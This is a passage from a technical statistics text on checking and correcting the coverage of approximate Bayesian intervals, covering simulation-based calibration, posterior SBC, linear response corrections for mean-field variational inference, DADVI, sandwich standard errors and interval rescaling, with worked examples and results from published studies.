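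A U-shaped histogram can mean that the intervals are narrower than the exact ones, but it also appears when the widths are right and the centres miss by random amounts, too high for some data sets and too low for others. When those misses have a standard deviation of one posterior standard deviation, coverage of 95% intervals falls to 83%.

Talts and colleagues ran SBC on ADVI for a simple linear regression, using 10,000 simulated data sets. The histogram for the slope was strongly lopsided because ADVI greatly underestimated the slope. The best mean-field fit to a nearly normal posterior has almost the right centre, so the underestimate more likely came from an optimiser that stopped too early.

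Small errors are easier to see in a cumulative plot, which shows the share of ranks at or below each value, than in a histogram. Talts and colleagues tested a Laplace-based method on a spatial model of HIV prevalence in Kenya with 1,000 simulated data sets. The histogram showed no obvious problem, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks, so the estimates were a little too high. They considered the method good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, where most samples would contain no cases.

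### How many data sets to simulate

If the true coverage is 95%, an estimate from N simulated data sets has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / N), which is 1.5 percentage points for 200 data sets and 0.7 for 1,000. An observed coverage of 95% is therefore compatible with a true coverage of about 91% to 97% for 200 data sets, and 93% to 96% for 1,000.

Large failures can be detected with far fewer simulated data sets. Over 20 data sets, an exact method's interval misses the true value five or more times with a probability of about 1 in 400, but the mean-field interval for θ1 at ρ = 0.9 does so 94% of the time. An analyst can therefore start with 20 data sets and simulate more only if the interval misses fewer than five times.

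The histogram needs more data sets than a single coverage figure, because each bin holds only some of the ranks. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 data sets per bin. With 1,000 data sets and 50 bins, 99% of the bins would hold between about 10 and 32 ranks through random variation alone.

If each fit takes 15 seconds, as it did for mean-field ADVI on the Prophet forecasting model, refitting 1,000 data sets takes about four hours on one processor. The refits can run in parallel, so it takes about 15 minutes on 16 processors.

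### What uniform ranks can hide

An approximation that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes SBC, because the true parameter values and the draws both come from the prior, which makes the ranks uniform. The interval 0 ± 1.96 from the one-observation example is such a case. This matters in practice because ABC with a very loose tolerance returns the prior, as do some very wide mean-field neural networks.

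Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, prove more generally that a method also passes if it computes the exact posterior from only part of the data, as long as the analyst ranks only parameters or functions of them. Suppose the example had two observations and a bug dropped one. The interval would be ±1.39 instead of ±1.13, but the ranks would still be uniform.

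Errors can also cancel across data sets. If an interval contains 99% of the exact posterior for half of the simulated data sets and 91% for the other half, its average coverage is 95%. Modrák and colleagues prove that whenever a wrong posterior passes SBC for some quantity, there are subsets of the data sets in which the ranks of that quantity are not uniform. An analyst could look for such subsets by splitting the simulations into groups, but each group would contain fewer data sets, and testing more groups would produce more false alarms.

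### Ranking quantities that depend on the data

Modrák and colleagues also recommend ranking quantities that depend on both the parameters and the data. The most useful is the log-likelihood of the whole simulated data set. The analyst computes it at the true parameter value and at each draw, then ranks the log-likelihood at the true value among those at the draws.

This detects the method that returns the prior. In the one-observation example, the log-likelihood is higher the closer θ is to y. The true θ generated y, so it tends to be closer to y than an unrelated draw from the prior. A prior draw has a lower likelihood than the true θ 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the exact posterior, so the true θ ranks too high.

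The tests used a normal model with two unknown means and a correlation of 0.8. Most used three observations per data set.

| Error in the posterior | Ranks of the two means | Log-likelihood of all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the prior | Pass | Fails after a handful of data sets |
| Ignores one observation of three | Pass | Fails after about 20 |
| Ignores one observation of 20 | Pass | Only a small discrepancy after 1,000 |
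| Right width for each mean, no correlation | Pass | First quantity to fail clearly |

The likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the third error fairly quickly. The last error is the kind a mean-field family makes when its individual variances happen to be right. The sum, difference and product of the means also revealed it, which is another reason to rank every combination of parameters that will appear in the results.

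The log-likelihood can be slow to reveal an error. Modrák and colleagues describe three ways to code a set of ordered proportions in Stan, one of which had a mistake in the formula for a change of variables. The mistake biased the results slightly, and someone looking at them informally would probably not have noticed. The smallest proportion and the log prior density revealed it soonest, while the log-likelihood took longer.

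In theory, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the approximate one detects any error, but computing it requires the exact posterior. Testing more quantities also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a correct method fails at least one 64% of the time. Modrák and colleagues therefore suggest ranking the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the analysis.

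### A symmetry test for variational fits

Almost every mean-field fit fails SBC because its intervals are too narrow, which makes the histograms U-shaped. Yao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker test, variational simulation-based calibration (VSBC), which checks only whether the histogram is symmetric. For each simulated data set, they compute the probability p that the fit assigns to values below the true one. They then compare the distribution of p with that of 1 − p, by eye or with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

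If the fitted and exact posteriors are both symmetric and the fit has the right mean, the histogram is symmetric too. An asymmetric histogram therefore suggests that the centre is biased. The mean-field fit in the running example passes VSBC at every ρ because its centre is exactly right. The mixture with hard labels would fail if the prior often produced overlapping clusters, because overlap makes its estimates too high.

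Some corrections widen an interval around the same centre, and VSBC is useful for deciding whether this could work. Passing VSBC is no evidence that the interval already has the right width. VSBC also has the weaknesses of SBC, since a method that returns the prior passes, and biases in opposite directions can cancel.

### Where to draw the true values

The prior is often a poor source of true parameter values for simulations. Analysts commonly choose wide priors, so many simulated data sets look nothing like the real one. A method may fail on those data sets and work well on the real data, or the reverse. A flat prior over an unbounded range isn't a probability distribution, so you can't draw true values from it.

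*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a proposal by Fazio and colleagues to add small portions of real or simulated data, which makes SBC more stable. Another option is to simulate at one fixed value, such as the estimate from the real data. This measures frequentist coverage at that value, and even the exact posterior's 95% intervals need not contain it 95% of the time.

Drawing the true parameter values from the posterior given the real data also gives the wrong coverage if the method is then refitted to the simulated data alone. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2024) shows this in the one-observation example, where the analyst draws θ from the exact posterior, simulates a new observation and fits the exact posterior to that observation. The refit pulls the estimate towards the prior mean of 0, although the true values came from a distribution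 centred on y/2, where y is the real observation. By the paper's formulas, the exact 95% interval appears to cover 98% of the true values if y was 0, and only 85% if it was 3.

### Posterior SBC

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *Posterior SBC* with a four-step procedure that refits the model to the real and simulated data together.

1. Fit the model to the real data and draw true values from the fit.
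2. Simulate a new data set at each true value.
3. Refit to the real data combined with the simulated data.
4. Rank each true value among the draws from its refit, and test the ranks for uniformity.

The method works because Bayes' rule can be applied to data in stages. The posterior from the real data acts as the prior for the simulated data, so this is ordinary SBC with a more concentrated prior. In the one-observation example, refitting to y and the simulated y′ gives N((y + y′)/3, 1/3). The difference between the true value and the centre of the refit has mean 0 and variance 1/3 for every y, so the 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage.

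| True values drawn from | Refit to | Coverage of exact 95% intervals in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | Simulated data | 95% |
| One fixed value, θ = 2 | Simulated data | 78% |
| Posterior given y = 3 | Simulated data | 85% |
| Posterior given y = 3 | Real and simulated data | 95% |

In practice, the draws in step 1 come from the approximation being tested. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because an error in either fit breaks the uniformity unless the two errors are consistent with each other.

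With mean-field VI, however, posterior SBC overestimates coverage because it takes the true values from a distribution that is too narrow, which makes them easier to cover. Suppose the running example at ρ = 0.9 comes from a regression with a flat prior and known noise, and the simulated data have the same predictors as the real data. Posterior SBC then gives a coverage of 73%, while the interval's actual coverage is 61%. If importance sampling can repair the first fit, sampling the true values from the reweighted draws removes this discrepancy.

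A method that always returns the prior also passes posterior SBC, because both fits are then the prior. Ranking the joint likelihood as well is again useful.

Säilynoja and colleagues compared prior and posterior SBC on three problems. In the first, they used MCMC to fit a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations, written either in terms of the group means or in terms of standardised group effects. In prior SBC with 500 simulated data sets, both versions seemed well calibrated. They then ran posterior SBC on two data sets. When the groups differed a lot and the noise was small, the version with standardised effects was miscalibrated. When the groups were nearly equal and the noise was large, the version with group means often overestimated the variation between groups.

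In the second problem, a model of the numbers of hares and lynxes from 1900 to 1920, prior SBC instead indicated a problem that posterior SBC did not. The wide prior often generated unrealistic populations, for which the sampler had trouble converging. Those runs were also slow, so 250 data sets from the prior took 6.5 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for 500 from the posterior. In the third problem, a neural posterior estimator passed prior SBC but was badly miscalibrated for one parameter on both real data sets.

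Posterior SBC tests a fit to about twice as much data as the analyst has. The posterior from the larger data set is usually narrower and closer to normal, so the test could miss a failure that occurs only with the original amount of data. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data in the first fit, so that the combined data set is closer in size to the original. They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the fit.

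### Estimating coverage at the observed data

SBC averages over many data sets, but the analyst wants to know how much of the exact posterior lies inside the interval for the data at hand. If the importance weights of a fit are reliable, the share of the total weight inside the interval estimates this proportion without any refits. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (Lee, Nicholls and Ryder, 2018) describes two methods that can work when such weights are unavailable, for example because the likelihood is intractable.

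Regression can estimate coverage at the real data. The analyst simulates data sets from the prior, as in SBC, and records a 1 if the interval contains the true value and a 0 if not. A logistic regression then predicts this result from a few summaries of each data set, and its predicted probability at the real data is the estimated coverage. This works because, among simulated data sets identical to the real one, the true values follow the exact posterior. A method that returns the prior no longer passes, since the regression would show 99.4% coverage at y = 0 and 74% at y = 3.

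The other method uses importance sampling. It draws parameter values from the approximate posterior, simulates a data set from each and keeps only the data sets that resemble the real data. To correct for drawing from the approximation instead of the prior, it weights each simulation by one over the approximate likelihood of the real data at that parameter value. It then estimates coverage as the weighted share of intervals that contain the parameter values used to simulate their data.

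Lee and colleagues tried both regression and importance sampling on an image of ice floes with 40 × 40 black or white pixels. They used the Ising model, in which neighbouring pixels tend to match and one parameter controls how strongly. Its likelihood contains a sum over all 2^1600 possible images. They replaced this sum with the sum for a grid whose opposite edges join, which has a known formula. This approximation gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.90 for the parameter. From 1,000 simulations each, the regression estimated the interval's coverage at 80% and importance sampling at 78%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A simpler regression, without a flexible curve, gave 85%.

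Lee and colleagues also tested variational Bayes on a mixture of two normal distributions with only 20 observations. The approximation treated the two means, the two variances and the mixing weight as independent. Nominal 90% intervals for the mean of the smaller component contained the true value in 71.9% of 2,000 simulated data sets, and actual coverage varied widely between data sets. They trained the regression on 10,000 other data sets, summarised by quantities from the variational fit such as the distance between the two estimated means. Measured against MCMC, the regression's estimate of coverage for a single data set had a typical error of 10 percentage points, compared with 33 when coverage was assumed to be 90%.

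Both methods become unreliable with complicated data. With many observations and no short list of good summaries, the simulated data sets may not surround the real one, and the regression has to extrapolate. Importance sampling can be left with too few useful simulations. Lee and colleagues started with 100,000 simulations for a model that grouped six types of car by price, but the effective number fell from 50 to 15 as they required a closer match to the real data, and the coverage estimate changed sharply. Importance sampling is also less reliable when the approximate posterior is too narrow, so Lee and colleagues would advise trying the regression first for mean-field intervals.

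## Correcting the covariance from a single fit

A mean-field fit often gets the centre of the posterior nearly right but its width wrong. Measuring that error on simulated data takes many refits, but correcting it may not require any. Linear response recovers the posterior covariance from how the fitted means change when the posterior changes slightly. Sandwich standard errors estimate how much the fitted values would vary from one data set to the next. An analyst can also avoid the problem by fitting a family that allows correlations.

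### Linear response

Suppose we multiply the posterior density by e^(tθ1), where t is a small number, and rescale it to integrate to one. This tilts the posterior towards larger values of θ1. In the running example, with variances of 1 and correlation ρ, the tilted posterior is still normal with the same covariance matrix, but its mean moves from (0, 0) to (t, ρt). As t changes, the mean of θ1 moves at rate 1, which is the variance of θ1, and the mean of θ2 moves at rate ρ, which is the covariance of θ1 and θ2.

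The same identity holds for any posterior that remains a proper distribution after a small tilt. When the tilt acts on θ_j, the mean of θ_i changes at a rate equal to the exact posterior covariance of θ_i and θ_j.

*Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2015) uses this identity to correct the variational covariance. It differentiates the variational mean instead of the exact one, because variational means are often accurate when variational variances are not. Physicists had used the idea earlier under the name linear response.

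Differentiating the mean does not require refitting the model to a tilted posterior. Let m be the vector of means under q, and give t one entry per parameter. The tilt adds tᵀm to the ELBO, so at the best fit

∇ELBO(m) + t = 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives dm/dt = −(∇²ELBO)⁻¹, the inverse of the ELBO's curvature. The ELBO is the average of log p(θ, y) under q plus the entropy of q. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the first part. If q belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and gamma distributions, the second derivatives of the entropy are −V⁻¹, where V is the covariance of q. The linear response estimate of the posterior covariance is therefore

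Σ̂ = (V⁻¹ − H)⁻¹ = (I − VH)⁻¹V

In general, m must include the means of both θ_j and θ_j² for each normal factor. The squares can be left out in the running example because the posterior means are 0.

The only term in the expected log posterior that links θ1 and θ2 is ρ m1 m2 / (1 − ρ²). H therefore has zeros on its diagonal and ρ/(1 − ρ²) off it. V is 1 − ρ² times the identity matrix, so VH has zeros on the diagonal and ρ off it. The inverse of I − VH has rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1), all divided by 1 − ρ². Multiplying by V cancels that divisor and leaves

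Σ̂ = rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1)

This is the exact covariance. At ρ = 0.9, the interval for θ1 widens from ±0.85 to ±1.96. The intervals for the sum and the difference are also correct, because Σ̂ includes the covariance that the mean-field fit left out.

The correction adds up feedback between the parameters. At ρ = 0.9, a tilt of t on θ1 first moves its mean by 0.19t, in proportion to its mean-field variance. That changes the best value for θ2, which moves θ1 again by 0.81 times as much, and so on. The total shift per unit of t is 0.19 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 1. The factor 0.81 is ρ², which also determines how slowly coordinate updates converge.

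Giordano and colleagues prove that the estimate is exact for every normal posterior, because mean-field gives the correct means both before and after the tilt. In the earlier model with ten observations per group, linear response would raise the coverage for the overall mean from 45% to 95% without rewriting the model.

Linear response can also help with a single skewed parameter. In the Poisson example with three events, the best normal q for log λ has variance 0.250 and mean log 4 − 1/8. A tilt of t changes that mean to log(4 + t) − 1/(2(4 + t)). The slope at t = 0 gives a corrected variance of 0.281, close to the exact 0.284. The corrected interval for the rate, 1.25 to 9.98, contains 95.1% of the posterior, but 3.8% lies below it and only 1.0% above. Linear response gives a mean and a covariance, so the analyst still has to assume a shape, and a normal distribution for log λ cannot capture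 its skew.

### Latent variables

Mean-field fits to mixture models are overconfident because q treats the labels as independent of the parameters. Linear response removes this error too. In the equal mixture of N(θ, 1) and N(−θ, 1) with a flat prior, the fitted mean m solves

m = average of x_i tanh(m x_i)

where tanh(m x_i) is the expected sign of observation i's cluster. A tilt adds t/n to the right-hand side. Differentiating gives

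dm/dt = 1 / (n × average of [1 − x_i² / cosh²(m x_i)])

In large samples, the average equals the information one observation carries when its label is unknown, which is 0.734 at θ = 1. Linear response therefore increases the variance from 1/n to 1.36/n and raises large-sample coverage from 91% to 95%. At θ = 0.5, it raises coverage from 75% to 95%.

Giordano and colleagues explain this agreement by showing that, in large samples, linear response with one block for the latent variables and one for the parameters is the same as supplemented EM. That older method corrects the standard errors of the EM algorithm, which finds maximum likelihood estimates when some data are missing.

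The matrix I − VH has a row for every unknown, including at least one for each observation's latent variables, so inverting it directly is impractical with a million observations. The latent variables of different observations usually have no direct link in the model, so eliminating them algebraically leaves a matrix whose size depends only on the number of global parameters. For a mixture of normals, the computation then grows linearly with the number of observations.

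### Tests against MCMC

Giordano and colleagues compared mean-field and linear response standard deviations with those from MCMC on three kinds of model.

One simulation used 100 data sets of 500 observations from a Poisson regression with a latent normal variable for each observation. The mean-field standard deviations were too small for both the slope and the precision of the latent variables. The linear response standard deviations matched MCMC for the slope in every data set, and for the precision in all but the most strongly correlated cases, where the mean-field estimate of the precision was itself biased.

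In a linear regression with 30 group effects, one of two covariates was constructed to be strongly correlated with the variable that the group effects multiply. Mean-field VI underestimated the standard deviation of that covariate's coefficient but not of the other's, and linear response corrected the underestimate.

The mixture tests used 10,000 observations from two overlapping normal clusters in two dimensions, repeated 198 times. Linear response estimates closely matched the standard deviations and covariances from MCMC. Another test used a two-cluster mixture fitted to 12,665 images of handwritten zeros and ones, reduced to 25 dimensions. The mean-field fit underestimated the standard deviations only for the clusters' precision matrices, and linear response estimated these correctly.

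In Giordano and Broderick (2018), *Covariance Matrices and Influence Scores for Mean Field Variational Bayes*, linear response took 3.4 seconds on average and MCMC took 307 seconds across 68 simulations of the same two-cluster design. In the paper's tests of how run time grows with problem size, the linear response times exclude the variational fit, which took about as long even though it started from the true values. A fit from an ordinary starting point would take longer.

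The advantage also shrinks as the dimension of the clusters grows. A mixture in P dimensions has about P² covariance entries per cluster, so in the worst case the time to invert the matrix grows as P⁶. Giordano and Broderick measured slightly less than quadratic growth over the dimensions they tried, but they say MCMC may be preferable for very high-dimensional problems.

All these comparisons are with the exact posterior of a correct model. They show that the corrected widths match those of the exact posterior, which gives good coverage only where the exact posterior has it.

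### When linear response fails

Linear response gives the correct covariance only if the variational mean changes with the tilt at the same rate as the exact mean. A constant error in the mean does not affect the derivative, so the corrected interval has the right width but the wrong centre. If the error changes with the tilt, the width is wrong too.

In the regression with group effects, the mean-field fit often estimated the precision of those effects badly. The corrected standard deviation for that precision was also inaccurate, though better than the uncorrected one. This problem usually arises with parameters that control variances, because their estimates depend on how much uncertainty q assigns to the other unknowns.

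In *Fast Variational Bayes for Large Spatial Data*, Song and Datta (2025) exclude such parameters from the correction. Their model explains the outcome at each location by covariates, a smooth spatial effect and random noise. Mean-field estimates of the noise variance and the two parameters that describe the spatial effect are typically biased. They therefore apply linear response only to the regression coefficients and the spatial effects, and take starting estimates of the spatial parameters from another package.

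With 1,000 simulated locations, the mean-field 95% intervals for the two coefficients covered 55% and 54%. After correction they covered 92% and 95%, compared with 94% for both under MCMC.

They also modelled forest height at 101,620 locations in Alaska, with tree cover as the covariate.

| | Slope for tree cover (95% interval) | Variance of the spatial effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.0157 (0.0153 to 0.0160) | 74.4 (73.8 to 75.1) |
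| Mean-field with linear response | 0.0204 (0.0166 to 0.0243) | 53.9 (53.4 to 54.4) |
| MCMC | 0.0202 (0.0166 to 0.0236) | 57.8 (52.4 to 60.7) |

The uncorrected slope interval is a tenth as wide as the MCMC interval and does not overlap it. The corrected interval is almost the same as the MCMC one. Linear response cannot shift an interval's centre, so the better slope estimate probably comes from the better spatial parameters. The interval for the spatial variance, which the correction does not change, is still only about an eighth as wide as it should be.

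Other failures follow from the derivation.

- **The optimiser stopped early.** The formula assumes that the ELBO has zero slope at the fit. At a true local maximum, Σ̂ always has positive variances, so a negative one is proof that the optimiser has not reached one.
- **The posterior has several peaks.** A tiny tilt does not move the fit from one peak to another, so Σ̂ describes only the peak that q found. Giordano and colleagues restricted their mixture tests to cases where the MCMC sampler also stayed with one labelling of the clusters.
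- **The labels are hard.** If the algorithm assigns each observation wholly to one cluster, a tiny tilt changes no labels. In the earlier example the variance stays at 1/n and the centre stays wrong.

A quick check is to compute k-hat for a normal distribution with the fitted mean and corrected covariance Σ̂. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, k falls from 0.9 for the mean-field fit to 0 for the corrected one. A high k-hat after correction means that the posterior is far from the corrected normal, but k-hat can still be low when the posterior has a distant peak that the normal misses.

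### DADVI

Standard ADVI cannot supply the true optimum that linear response needs, because its changing random draws never let the fit settle. Giordano, Ingram and Broderick (2023), in *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective*, solve this by making the draws once. Their method, deterministic ADVI or DADVI, draws N vectors z_1, …, z_N from a standard normal distribution, with N = 30 by default, and maximises

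Σ_j log σ_j + (1/N) Σ_n log p(μ + σz_n, y)

over the fitted means μ and standard deviations σ. The product σz_n multiplies entry by entry. Because the draws stay fixed, this is an ordinary function with exact slopes and second derivatives. A standard optimiser can find its maximum to high accuracy, and convergence is easy to check.

The fixed draws also introduce error in the fitted means. For a normal posterior, each mean is off by σ_j times the average of that parameter's 30 draws, typically 0.18 mean-field standard deviations. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, this is about 0.08 posterior standard deviations. The error does not change when the posterior is tilted, so it drops out of the derivative, and the linear response covariance is exact for any set of 30 draws.

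The accuracy holds for quantities that the analyst chooses in advance. With D parameters and N draws, some weighted sum of the fitted means is off by about √(D/N) mean-field standard deviations, or 10 for 3,000 parameters and 30 draws. Someone who searched thousands of combinations for the most striking result could easily find such a sum. To detect such problems, Giordano and colleagues estimate how much each reported mean would change with new draws, and recommend a larger N if that change is not small compared with the posterior standard deviation.

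For large models, inverting the full matrix of second derivatives would make linear response too slow. Implementations instead solve one system of linear equations for each reported quantity, using an iterative method that never builds the matrix. Because each quantity needs its own solve, this works well for 20 predictions but poorly for 20,000.

Tests of DADVI covered 53 textbook models and four larger ones. The largest was a model of US presidential polls with 15,098 parameters, for which MCMC took almost 11 hours. With 30 draws, DADVI usually converged faster than the stochastic methods, which included the adaptive method of Welandawe and colleagues and often stopped too early or had to be cut off. Its posterior means were about as accurate as theirs, and its standard deviations from linear response were more accurate. Given enough time, stochastic ADVI tended to reach a slightly better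 ELBO, so DADVI's advantages are its reliability and its covariances.

Fixed draws fail for full-rank families in high dimensions. With 30 draws and 100 parameters, some directions are orthogonal to every draw. The optimiser can widen q indefinitely in those directions without changing any of the 30 evaluated points, so the log determinant that replaces the log σ term in the objective rises without limit. In the directions that the draws do cover, the fit shrinks towards the posterior mode. Avoiding this takes more draws than parameters, and an accurate fit may take many more. Giordano and colleagues leave open whether the number of draws must grow with the number of parameters, D, or with D². In parallel work on smaller models, Burroni and colleagues used up to 262,144 draws for full-rank fits.

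### Sandwich standard errors

Linear response estimates the covariance of the exact posterior, so it also reproduces that posterior's errors. In the earlier regression where the actual noise variance was three times the assumed one, the linear response interval would have 74% coverage, the same as the exact interval. An analyst who wants frequentist coverage can use the sandwich covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n instead.

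Westling and McCormick (2019) proposed this for variational estimates. The variational estimate maximises a sum with one term per observation, namely that observation's contribution to the variational log-likelihood M(θ). The sandwich covariance applies to any estimate of this kind, and the calculation uses only the original fit:

1. Compute the slope of each observation's term at the fitted value θ̂.
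2. Multiply each slope vector by its own transpose and average the results to get D.
3. Average the second derivatives of the terms and reverse the sign to get V. The local distribution q(z) for each observation must readjust as θ changes.
4. Compute V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n and take θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.

The readjustment in step 3 is easy to overlook. In the soft-label mixture at θ = 1, the slopes have variance D = 0.734. With readjustment, V is also 0.734 and the sandwich variance is the correct 1.36/n. If the label probabilities are held fixed, V is 1 and the sandwich variance is 0.734/n, which is smaller than the uncorrected mean-field variance. Coverage is then 85%, compared with 91% without any correction.

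In the regression with the wrong noise variance, sandwich intervals reach 95% coverage for every coefficient and every weighted sum in large samples. They cover the value that the variational estimate converges to, which is not always the true value, as the example with hard labels showed.

Sandwich intervals also ignore the prior, so they are confidence intervals built from a variational estimate. With little data, they may differ a lot from credible intervals. They also tend to be too narrow in small samples, because the slopes are computed from the same observations the model was fitted to. In a linear regression with 100 observations and 20 coefficients, where every observation has equal influence, the sandwich variance averages 80% of the correct variance, and a 95% interval contains the true value about 92% of the time.

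The method needs many independent terms. In a model with group effects, the independent units are the groups, so a survey of 50,000 people in 20 regions gives only 20 terms. Time series and spatial data need a different version of D that allows for dependence between observations.

DADVI should also make the sandwich covariance available for black-box models. Giordano and colleagues note that its exact optimum permits the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how the estimate responds when each observation's weight changes slightly. Summing the squares of these responses gives the sandwich covariance.

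### Structured and full-rank families

Fitting a richer family makes a correction unnecessary but takes more computation. In the comparison by Giordano and colleagues, full-rank ADVI was too slow for every model with more than 176 parameters. Structured families keep only the correlations that are likely to matter.

One option is a factor covariance, BBᵀ plus a diagonal matrix, where B has one row per parameter and a small number K of columns. For 4,000 parameters, a full-rank normal has about 8 million numbers to fit, while a factor version with K = 20 has 88,000. The factor version works well when a few shared causes produce most of the correlation. If 100 parameters all have pairwise correlation 0.1, a single factor reproduces the posterior exactly, and coverage of the interval for their total rises from 43% to 95%.

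Klein and Kauermann (2022), in *Actor Heterogeneity and Explained Variance in Network Models*, used 20 factors for models of social networks in which every member has a separate tendency to form links. The fitted standard errors were still too small, so Klein and Kauermann corrected them in one step, without refitting. They simulated networks from the fitted model, estimated the inverse Fisher information from the simulated statistics, and rescaled each parameter's variance to match it. They kept the fitted correlations unchanged.

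In their simulations, this correction brought coverage closer to the nominal level, with intervals slightly too wide. The inverse Fisher information leaves out the prior, which may explain the extra width. The correction also leaves any errors in the correlations unchanged. Applied to the mean-field fit in the running example at ρ = 0.9, it would give the right interval for each parameter, but the interval for their sum would have only 84% coverage.

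In spatial models, by contrast, each location's effect depends mostly on its neighbours. One family that Song and Datta tried links each spatial effect to a few nearby ones, typically three to five. Another also links the spatial effects to the regression coefficients. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the two coefficients.

| Method | 1,000 locations | 5,000 locations | 10,000 locations |
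|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| Neighbours linked | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| Neighbours and coefficients linked | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| Mean-field with linear response | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| MCMC | 94% | 95% | 96% |

Linking neighbouring effects did little to improve the intervals for the coefficients, because the important correlation was between the coefficients and the spatial effects. Mean-field with linear response had better coverage than either structured family at 1,000 locations and was faster. The family with linked neighbours took about a third as long as MCMC.

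On the forest data, the family that links only neighbours gave a slope interval of 0.0281 to 0.0293, entirely above the MCMC interval of 0.0166 to 0.0236. Both structured families gave intervals for the spatial variance about an eighth as wide as the MCMC interval. Using a richer family for some parameters is therefore no evidence that the intervals for the others are accurate.

If the posterior has elliptical contours and a concave log density, the location-scale theorem described earlier implies that a full-rank fit's interval widths can be wrong only by a factor common to all of them. For example, suppose the log density of two parameters falls in proportion to the distance from the centre, with distance scaled to be constant on each elliptical contour, so that the tails are heavier than a normal's. The best full-rank normal then has the right correlation, but its standard deviation for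 every weighted sum of the parameters is 8% too small, and each nominal 95% interval contains about 92% of the posterior. A skewed or funnel-shaped posterior does not meet these conditions, so a full-rank fit can be nearly right for one parameter and badly wrong for another.

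## Rescaling intervals with simulated data sets

Simulation-based calibration refits the model to simulated data sets to measure how often an approximate interval misses the true value. The same refits show how much wider or narrower the interval should be, and the analyst can apply that correction to the fit on the real data. This takes hundreds of refits, but it works for any algorithm and needs no derivatives of the ELBO.

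### One factor for all data sets

Cai and colleagues draw true parameter values from the prior, simulate a data set from each draw, and fit each data set, as in simulation-based calibration. They then choose a single factor k so that stretching every fitted distribution around its mean by k gives correct coverage, and apply the same k to the fit to the real data.

They find k in two ways. The coverage search tries a grid of factors and keeps the one whose 95% intervals contain the truth closest to 95% of the time. The z-score rule computes, for each simulated data set,

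z = (true value − fitted mean) / fitted standard deviation

and takes the standard deviation of these z-scores as k.

In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the z-scores for θ1 have a standard deviation of 1/√0.19 = 2.29, and multiplying the mean-field interval by that factor gives the exact interval, ±1.96. The factor is 3.16 for the sum and 0.73 for the difference. Cai and colleagues correct one quantity at a time and do not try to correct the joint distribution.

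To test the method, they made the posterior in the one-observation example three times too narrow, so the correct factor was k = 3. They then applied the method to mean-field ADVI on the eight-schools model, where the quantity of interest was the average coaching effect across all schools. The table shows the factors they found.

| Nominal level | Toy example, coverage search | Toy example, z-score rule | Eight schools, coverage search | Eight schools, z-score rule |
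|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| 90% | 2.98 | 3.08 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| 80% | 3.07 | 3.08 | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| 50% | 3.17 | 3.08 | 2.46 | 2.48 |

After rescaling, all but one of the reported coverages were within three percentage points of the nominal level. The exception is the 90% interval in the eight-schools model, with a reported coverage of 98.7%. This must be a misprint, because the 95% interval is rescaled by the same factor, so it contains the 90% interval, yet it covers only 94.9%.

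The z-score rule gives a more stable factor than the coverage search. If the z-scores are normal, the factor's relative standard error with L simulated data sets is 1/√(2L), which is 2.2% for 1,000 data sets and 5% for 200. A 5% error in k changes the coverage of a 95% interval by about one percentage point. For the same precision, the coverage search needs about 1.8 times as many data sets at the 95% level and 3.6 times as many at the 99% level. But it can give a different factor for each level, which matters if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape as well as the wrong width.

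### Why shifted centres raise the factor

Cai and colleagues write that the ADVI posteriors in the eight-schools model are about twice as wide as the MCMC ones. They must mean half as wide, because they then explain why widening the ADVI posteriors by a factor of 2 is not enough. If the ADVI posteriors were twice as wide, a rescaling factor of 2.48 would mean that their centres typically missed by almost five posterior standard deviations.

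The factor exceeds 2 because the ADVI posteriors are also in the wrong place. The size and direction of the shift change from one simulated data set to the next, and average out to about zero. Measured in exact posterior standard deviations, let s be the fitted standard deviation and d the typical size of the shift. The truth varies around the exact mean with variance 1, and the shift adds d², so

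k² = (1 + d²) / s²

With s = 0.5 and k = 2.48, d is about 0.73. If the shifts are roughly normal, rescaling the 95% interval by a factor of 2 would give it only 89% coverage.

The larger factor restores the average coverage, but the interval for any particular data set can still be wrong. The rescaled interval is 24% wider than the exact one. It contains 98.5% of the exact posterior probability when the shift is zero and 83% when the shift is twice its typical size. Adding a constant shift to the correction, which Cai and colleagues also describe, does not help here because the shifts average to zero. The analyst would do better to reduce the shifts before rescaling, for example by running the optimiser for longer or writing the model with standardised school effects.

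### Correcting US employment estimates

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly employment estimates for small domains, each a combination of an industry and an area. It uses ADVI because MCMC can take too long for the monthly schedule. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (Savitsky and Gershunskaya, 2024; journal version 2026) proposes a way to correct the intervals for those domains.

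The procedure resembles that of Cai and colleagues, but it draws the true values from the fit to the real data instead of from the prior.

1. Fit the model to the real data. For domain i, this gives a mean m_i and a variance v_i.
2. Draw, for example, 500 sets of true values θ_i from this fit, simulate a data set from each and refit.
3. For each refit, compute the pivot T_i = (refitted mean − θ_i) / refitted standard deviation.
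4. Let c_i be the standard deviation of T_i over the refits, and replace v_i with c_i v_i.

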